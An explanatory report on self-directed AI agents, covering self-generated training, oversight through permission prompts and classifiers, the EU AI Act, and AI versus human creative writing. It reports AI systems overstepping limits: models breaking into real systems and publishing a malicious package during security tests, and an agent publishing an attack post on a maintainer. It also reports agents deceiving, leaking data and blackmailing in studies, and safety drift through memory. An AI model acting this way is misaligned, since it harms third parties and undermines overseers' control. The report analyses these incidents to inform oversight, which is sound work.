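All these methods depend on a score, and the score is most trustworthy in code and formal mathematics. Skills learned there carry over to some extent. Absolute Zero's coding exercises improved its maths, and R-Zero's maths questions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests by 7.5 points. But those tests also have answer keys, so they can't show whether this practice makes a model better at tasks without them, such as writing a eulogy or choosing a research topic.

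Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero would be hard to apply to creative writing or conversation, because neither has a clear standard of correctness. A majority vote among a model's own stories would select the most typical one. GEPA is more adaptable, since it can use written comments from human graders as well as error messages. However, the graders would then do the evaluation that Python does elsewhere, more slowly and at greater expense.

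There is no answer key for judging whether a task is worthwhile. Success rates measure difficulty, and wording or prediction scores measure novelty, but a task can be difficult and new without being useful. Even in mathematics, where Lean checked every proof, Bailey and colleagues needed target problems and a rubric to deal with this.

An always-on assistant faces a similar difficulty when it decides what to look into next. Software can confirm that a refund arrived, but only the user can judge whether chasing it was worth the interruption. The assistant could learn from which suggestions people accept, but that would also reward suggestions that are easy to approve.

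## Whether self-direction makes AI systems less safe

People arguing about whether self-direction is dangerous often confuse three problems. An agent can pursue an assigned goal by means that its user would never have accepted. It can set itself a task that is harmful, rather than merely useless. Its behaviour can also become less safe as it learns from its own output.

The evidence is strongest for the risk that AI models will use harmful means to complete assigned tasks, because they have broken into real organisations' computers while doing so. There is evidence of drift from laboratory experiments, but little from everyday use. The risk that agents will set themselves harmful tasks remains mostly theoretical, apart from one notorious case whose details outsiders cannot check.

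### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside computer systems without permission. All four happened during routine security exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They also ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

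No one told the models to attack a real organisation or stepped in while they did it. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no new human messages. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. It later tested this explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of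 harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same results without the hours of work before them. These copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the original had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about the consequences. The comparison suggests that a long self-prompted run can lead a model into a mistake it would otherwise avoid. However, the fresh copies also had no task to finish, so the pressure to finish one may explain the difference instead.

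The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model stopped once it realised it was on the real internet, but carried on in most reruns. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to end its task.

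None of the models abandoned the exercise for a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or cooperate with other agents. The incidents fit the instrumental-goals prediction that a capable system will seek whatever access helps with its task, but they don't support the related prediction that it will resist being switched off.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of those runs probably gave the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone. A simulated version of the faulty exercise is a better test of the models' tendencies, and in it Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so they might behave better on the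 real internet.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Other incidents make it hard to attribute everything to one faulty test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions after the institute's testers had deliberately given it internet access.

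### Risky choices in ordinary jobs

The security exercises involved requests for an attack of some kind, so we can learn little from them about an assistant doing office work. Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents in more ordinary situations. Each agent received a job, a log of recent events and a set of tools, and decided what to do. The scenarios, written by a language model, contained no harmful requests and had at least one safe solution. In one, staff at an overwhelmed hospital are waiting for an assistant to summarise patient records. The assistant can keep working at its normal speed or upload the confidential records to an outside service.

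On average, the agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios. They disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios that tempted them to do so and deceived someone in 37.0% of those that invited deception, but they used blackmail in only 0.3%. They took risky actions more often when they had a chance to save effort (26.0%) than when they faced a threat of shutdown or restrictions (15.8%).

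When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to judge the risky actions in their scenarios, it approved of 3.25% of them, but when it ran as an agent in the full scenarios, it took the risky action 20% of the time. A model's answers to ethical questions are therefore a poor guide to how it will act.

These percentages don't show how often agents misbehave in real offices, because every scenario contained a temptation. The agents tested are also older than current ones, and the best of them, Claude 4.5, took the risky action in only 10.7% of scenarios. Although the agents chose their own actions, they were working on jobs assigned in the scenarios. Most of these results therefore concern harmful ways of doing assigned work, such as uploading the hospital's records, more than tasks the agents set themselves.

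An agent's assigned personality also affected how often it took risks. GPT-4.1 took the risky action in 103 of 400 scenarios (25.75%) when the researchers described it as tolerant of risk, and in 68 (17%) when they described it as averse to risk. Owners of OpenClaw agents often write descriptions like these, and one such description may have contributed to the best-known case of an agent acting against a person.

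### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, declined it. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who had told it to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software, schedule its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

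The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is almost certainly missing a "not". The Decoder also reports that the operator denied commissioning the post.

According to its personality file, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and not stand down when it was right, but shouldn't be "an asshole". The agent was invited to edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about standing down appeared, so the agent may have written some of the text that made it combative.

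The operator says they gave the agent permission to publish and reply without approval, and there is no known instruction to attack anyone. Nobody can confirm this account, because the operator is anonymous and has released no private logs. A post on the agent's blog contains a nearly identical personality file, but the operator could publish there too, so the match is weak evidence.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an AI wrote it. The agent was active for 59 hours without a long break. It researched and wrote posts of about a thousand words faster than a person could have by hand, and the posts contained obvious made-up errors typical of language models. These facts make a human author unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a short instruction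 from the operator, which would have left no public trace.

If Shambaugh is right, the agent set itself a harmful task that no person had specified. But he also thinks it was trying to shame him into accepting its code, which would make the attack a means to its assigned goal of contributing to open-source software. That makes the case a less clear example of a self-set harmful goal than it first appears.

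### How far people steered Moltbook

MJ Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on January 28, 2026 and in theory admitted only AI agents. More than 150,000 registered within three days. Some wrote about being conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism or published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. To many people, this looked like agents choosing hostile goals on their own.

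But people had a lot of influence over the posts. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that owners wrote files setting out each agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. People could also post directly through an agent's account. The security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which accounts were running by themselves. A timer wakes an OpenClaw agent at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted:

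irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

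These are shares of accounts, not of posts, and timing is only an indirect clue to human involvement. An agent might post irregularly because it skips a turn when it has nothing to add, and a person could dictate a post that goes out on schedule. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the posts' wording and the account owners' profiles, but neither matched the timing. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. Still, people can intervene in so many ways that the manifestos are very weak evidence that agents will turn against humanity by themselves.

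10a Labs is mainly concerned about a more practical danger, that a few people could use a forum for AI agents to send harmful instructions to thousands of trusting agents at once. Its classifier labelled 18.3% of about 229,000 forum posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Roughly 70% of those were in the manipulative category, which 10a Labs admits may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.5% of all posts.

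### How agents drift as they learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise from an agent's own learning, without an attacker. They looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model, memory, tools and workflow (the series of model calls that produces an answer).

| What changes | What the researchers tested | Result |
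|---|---|---|
| Model | Safety before and after training on self-generated data | All the models became less safe |
| Memory | Requests for malicious code, before and after a coding agent saved lessons from its work | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Building a tool for a harmless job, then reusing it where security mattered | Unsafe in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models |
| Workflow | Requests for malicious code, before and after software optimised the workflow for ordinary coding | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

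The agent in the memory experiment, which used a large Qwen coding model, worked on real programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The model didn't change, but with these notes in its prompt it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. It produced the harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate again, but only to 66.9%.

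The workflow began as a single model call. Over 20 rounds, software tested changes and kept those that improved scores on ordinary programming tasks. The winning version generated three answers and chose one. That choice favored detailed answers, so it could pick a working malicious program over a harmless imitation. The extra attempts alone could account for most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt independently had the original 36.3% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only about 4.8% of the time.

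Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of a simulated customer service agent every ten rounds and saw little change until round 60. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its memory then led it to offer refunds to earn good ratings, much as false beliefs in the island agents' notes had shaped their later actions.

The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift because they include no earlier, safer behaviour for comparison. They show that agents often write insecure software and then trust it. Agents were even worse at spotting malicious code hidden in other people's projects. The best of six models rejected only 7.3% of these projects, though a direct instruction to check for danger raised its rejection rate to 69%.

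It is less clear that self-direction causes the drift. Shao and colleagues had no comparison group that learned a similar amount from human-written lessons or exercises. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless data made by people can also weaken a model's refusals. In the memory experiment, too, people supplied the programming problems. The experiments show that learning can erode safety when only performance is rewarded, but they don't show that an agent becomes less safe because it chose what to learn.

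Some of the self-trained models came from Absolute Zero, the system in which one model invents coding tasks and solves them. Its developers had found that the reasoning of a version trained from Llama 3.1 8B included an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment".

The model was designing a deliberately baffling program at the time, and the proposer gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, so "outsmart" is a fair but grandiose description of its job. The developers mentioned several worrying passages but gave no count and reported no resulting harmful action. They concluded that this kind of training needs oversight. The loss of safety that Shao and colleagues measured supports that conclusion much better than the quotation does. Extra safety training afterwards raised one Absolute Zero model's share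 of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

### Whether isolated agents must become unsafe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that drift is unavoidable under certain conditions. They claim that no group of agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

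1. Human standards of safety correspond to an ideal pattern of outputs, in which some responses are common and others are rare or absent. Agents are less safe the further their outputs depart from this pattern.
2. In each round, the agents generate N outputs and train only on those.
3. A safe behaviour that makes up a share p of their outputs will be missing from the whole sample with probability (1 − p)^N.
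4. Training does nothing to preserve a missing behaviour, so it becomes rarer and is even more likely to be missing next time.
5. Because the group is isolated, nothing restores the behaviour, and the agents move further from the ideal.

Suppose one output in 1,000, on average, is a refusal to help with a certain scam, and the agents train on 1,000 outputs per round. The chance that no such refusal appears in a round is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the refusals become half as common, the chance rises to about 61% in the next round.

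The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than "unavoidable". Under one result, an isolated group can't gain information about human standards but could keep what it has. The main theorem applies only when human standards call for some safe behaviour fairly often and the agents already almost never show it. It therefore better explains how a gap between the agents' behaviour and human standards might widen than how one would open. The fourth step is also an assumption. Practice at refusing one scam might preserve refusals of similar ones, so the formal version requires related behaviours to be missing from the sample as well.

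Moltbook doesn't meet these conditions, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed community and use Crustafarianism as an example of agents losing touch with reality. People wrote the agents' personality files, prompted the agents and posted through their accounts. Reading the forum also doesn't retrain a model, though it can change an agent's notes.

Absolute Zero comes closer. Its training loop is isolated in the relevant sense, because Python checks whether the model's answers are correct but provides no information about what people consider safe. Commercial developers usually break this isolation by adding safety training and testing, so the argument is more relevant to a long, unchecked stage of self-training than to a finished product.

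Wang and colleagues also ran two groups of agents based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the group that retrained its models, the average harmfulness of responses to manipulative requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Harmfulness rose more slowly in the group that only accumulated memories, but truthfulness declined faster. These results fit the theory, but the model was already easy to manipulate. The experiment also had no comparison group that received outside corrections, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

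The suggested remedies all weaken the isolation or limit how long it lasts. For example, a person or a separate program could remove unsafe outputs before the agents train on them, or developers could regularly compare the agents with the original model and restore an earlier version if the agents had strayed too far. The timing of these checks would matter. If developers had tested the refund agent only at rounds 50 and 100, they would have found nothing wrong at round 50 and discovered the problem about 40 rounds late.

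## Whether people can supervise agents they no longer prompt

Permission prompts, audits and tests for drift all depend on someone noticing a problem and acting on it. People who write each prompt themselves do much of this without trying, because they read each answer before writing the next prompt. When an agent writes its own prompts, supervision becomes a separate job, and recent experiments suggest people do parts of it badly.

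### What a person gives up

The always-on assistant rearranged a house move while its owner did nothing. With a chatbot, the owner would have had to read the removal firm's email, decide that the new date mattered and type a request before anything happened. Because an always-on assistant starts work without a request, its owner decides only whether to stop it.

The owner also knows less about the situation. Someone who opens the log at noon finds a proposed date and has to work out where it came from. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the same difficulty in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation*. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who only watches an automatic system lacks that feel when something fails, and must act on very little information.

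There may also be too little time to act. If an agent acts every five seconds and its owner needs a minute to understand what it is doing, it will have taken 12 more actions by then. Summer Yue faced this problem when she ran to her computer to stop OpenClaw deleting her inbox. Bainbridge thought that if a plant could fail within seconds, the response had to be automatic. In her view, if engineers couldn't make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

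The ironies in her title come from how designers divide the work. They automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate. The operator's skills fade from lack of use, although an emergency demands more skill than usual. And if the company installed a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person who must judge the computer's decisions has "an impossible task".

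Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

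Her argument applies only partly to agents, because an owner can pause most of them and read the log, while a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to catch up. The comparison is closest for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. A recruiter who accepts a program's ranking of candidates without reading their applications may be showing this bias. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people answer so many permission prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even someone who doesn't trust an agent may approve its hundredth request of the day without reading it closely.

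A high approval rate is hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that treats every approval as a sign of trust could loosen its controls when its users are just tired.

Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to support a sound decision (a few reports involved both). Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the files, so attention alone may not help.

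Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still be careless about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, so knowing about the problems probably didn't cause the careless approvals, but it evidently didn't prevent them. The survey relied on self-reported answers from a sample that was not representative.

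Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents more than the people using them. They argue that companies tell users to check agents' work but provide almost none of the tools to do so, and that long use of AI wears down the critical thinking that checking requires. They want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the capability of agents. Their position paper does not test whether its proposals work.

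### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models. It includes data on how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works between starting and stopping, a period called a turn. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' habits probably contributed to it.

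New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. In Feng and colleagues' terms, they have moved from approver towards observer.

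The Decoder reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still run without interruption. Some of the rise could happen without users paying more attention, because a person who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing the next one, but after switching to automatic approval they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

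Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had enough help to continue alone. The common reasons don't include stopping a dangerous action. People seem to be good at noticing that the agent has misunderstood them, which is valuable, but we can't tell from the data how many dangerous actions they missed.

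The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions give the user a chance to decide, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure, so it won't ask when it is confidently wrong.

### A trial with one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test of whether people catch dangerous actions. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Approving the dangerous command had no effect, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

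The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to its automatic classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Readers can calculate the remaining figures from the published overlap between the two.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
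| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six commands that the classifier missed. If either could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

A weak second checker can still be useful if it catches different things from the first. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 13.6% of the 116 commands it allowed, or roughly 16, but they blocked only six. So the testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also blocked, and did worse on the ones it allowed.

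The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain this decline but not most of the misses, because even fresh testers missed about five commands in six. Some may not have read the prompts or may not have understood the commands.

The testers may also have had little reason to care, because the projects weren't their own and anyone who assumed the environment was harmless would have been right. Each person saw only one planted command, so the trial can't show whether people improve after a mistake. Anthropic, which ran the study, also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts, because it sells the product and says that business customers who use automatic review submit about 25% more code changes.

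The choice of clearly dangerous commands may have favoured the classifier. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. These limits make the exact figures doubtful, but they probably don't reverse the result. To match the classifier, people working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to catch a dangerous command.

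Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

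According to Anthropic, users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions with all permission checks turned off. For these users, the classifier adds a check where there was none. The company made automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. The trial covered only coding, so it is much weaker evidence for the apps.

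### When people do better

People did much better in an experiment with fewer and plainer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on automatic review, and a third set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

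The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. By Yan's figures, it let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, so it blocked about 40%. That was 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review, which would put those two at about 60% and 54%.

So 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, written in everyday language, and had no other work to do. They could also recognise the overreach because they knew what they had asked for. Anthropic's testers had to spot a technical danger while thinking about something else. Because the two studies used different tasks, comparing their results can't show which of these differences mattered most.

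Setting rules in advance could give people back the chance to decide that they lose when agents prompt themselves, but the rules failed here, and most participants put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already at work. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

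### Reviewing the task instead of the action

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that people could supervise by deciding whether a task is worth doing and what it may affect, while leaving most individual steps to software.

A plan is usually in ordinary language, and it arrives before the agent has done much. The person judging it can also use knowledge the agent may lack, such as whether they still want to move house on the 16th. There are fewer plans than actions to review. If an assistant sets itself eight tasks a day and takes 25 actions on each, its owner can review eight plans or 200 actions.

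Wu and colleagues offer some support for this. The developers in their survey intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. A person reading a good plan could notice a misunderstanding or an unsuitable approach, and unrequested changes would be easier to detect if the plan stated its scope. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

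But the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't prove that people review plans well. Most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People treat a plan as a draft and may reject it because they have thought of something better. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often people are right to object. A fair test would repeat the August trial with a planted plan, such as one that pursued a task the user had no reason to want, and count how many people stopped it.

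Approving a task also doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out acceptably. A user might let an agent tidy a folder, then find that it deleted files they wanted to keep. An agent may learn something halfway through that changes the task, so it would need to ask again whenever the scope grew. And if it proposed 50 tasks a day, approval fatigue would probably return.

Reviewing tasks therefore makes most sense alongside automatic screening of actions, which can also make the remaining prompts more worth reading. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. Someone who reviews them all will find one dangerous action per thousand prompts. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of the real cases of overstepping. At those rates, it would stop about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. If it sent those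 48 to a person for review, about one in six would be dangerous.

In auto mode, the classifier usually sends a refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This saves users time, but they may learn little about what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

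### What a classifier can't judge about a choice of task

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the classifier judges the actions and not how persuasively the agent justifies them. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the job might belong to somebody else.

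This works best when the user has assigned a specific goal. A task that an assistant sets itself under a standing instruction may not appear in any message from the user. "Sort out anything to do with the move" could cover answering the removal firm, cancelling the broadband or giving notice on the flat. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Loose standing instructions would probably cause more of these mistakes.

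A classifier that looks for danger also doesn't assess whether a safe task is worth doing. An agent could spend all night reorganising files that nobody opens, and every step might be harmless and easy to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the related point that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

An action that looks ordinary can have a harmful purpose. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had told it to write a blog, so publishing a post was authorised, and it destroyed nothing. To prevent the attack on Scott Shambaugh, a reviewer would have had to read the post and recognise that nobody had asked the agent to shame a volunteer.

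Knowing which tasks came from a person would help the reviewer. When one of Anthropic's agents hands work to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handover, while the task is still recognisable as an agent's choice. Always-on assistants could preserve the same information by labelling each task in their notes with who proposed it. A second model could then compare the agent's own proposals with what its owner had asked for, though it would still have to guess what the owner wanted.

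Automatic monitoring may become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from tests at the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Examples given by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL include software for screening job applicants, scoring credit, education and critical infrastructure. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

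- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

The measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

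Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that regulators should avoid such a rule because it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if regulators followed this advice, but its own trial and the reports of damaged files both support it. The same evidence counts against a provider that relies only on permission prompts for oversight, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

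The provision on automation bias looks weak. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew about security problems were no more careful in approving actions. Bainbridge's suggestions were more practical. She wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or to practise on a simulator if that was impossible. An employer could similarly have staff handle some cases without the agent, or insert occasional errors in a training exercise to see whether staff notice them.

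Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

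Most personal assistants will probably fall outside Article 14 even then, because the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, and managing someone's email isn't a high-risk purpose. This classification could be hard to apply to assistants that set their own tasks. If a shop owner tells an assistant to "help my business grow" and it starts ranking job applicants, it is doing high-risk work that neither its maker nor its owner planned.

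## How AI creative work compares with that of skilled people

A supervisor deciding whether to accept an agent's work may want to know if a skilled person would have done it better. The fairest way to find out is a blind comparison, in which the judges don't know who or what made each work. Nearly all blind comparisons test only production, one of the four jobs in creative work. A person has normally chosen the subject and written the brief, so a model that wins has shown that it can do good work to order, but not that it could have decided what to make.

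### Poetry and literary prose

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known early comparison in 2024. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, a very weak model by current standards, for poems in the style of ten poets, including Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and used the first poems it produced rather than picking the best. Their 1,634 participants correctly identified whether a poem was human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. A second group rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. But most of these readers were not experts, and they may have preferred poems that were easier to understand.

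*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with 28 writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and models received the same detailed instructions about content, and each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the voice of a famous author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model. No writer judged their own work.

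When the models had only a prompt, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then trained a separate version of ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the readers' preference reversed. The table gives the approximate share of choices that went to the AI passage. The first row is derived from the researchers' published odds ratios.

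| | Experts, on style | Experts, on quality | General readers, on style | General readers, on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| After training on the author's works | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The extra training removed many of the clichés that experts disliked. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those produced after the training. The training and the generated text together cost a median of $81 per author.

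The experts agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the experts scored 0.41 and the general readers scored 0.08. The general readers therefore preferred AI only slightly on average, and their tastes varied widely.

The experts' change of mind is impressive, but the contest tested imitation. A model trained on everything Han Kang had published competed with a writer imitating her, not with Han Kang herself. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task also required originality, because the passages had new content and the writers had to choose every word. That is a fair point about the sentences, but people chose the author to imitate, the content of the passage and the training books. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a model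 can sustain a plot. The results might be different now, since all three models are about two years old.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report similar results. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases after the extra training. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases. This paper also has 28 expert writers, three models and 50 authors, so it is probably another analysis of the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication. It adds interviews with the writers, some of whom lost confidence in their own taste when they learned which passages they had preferred.

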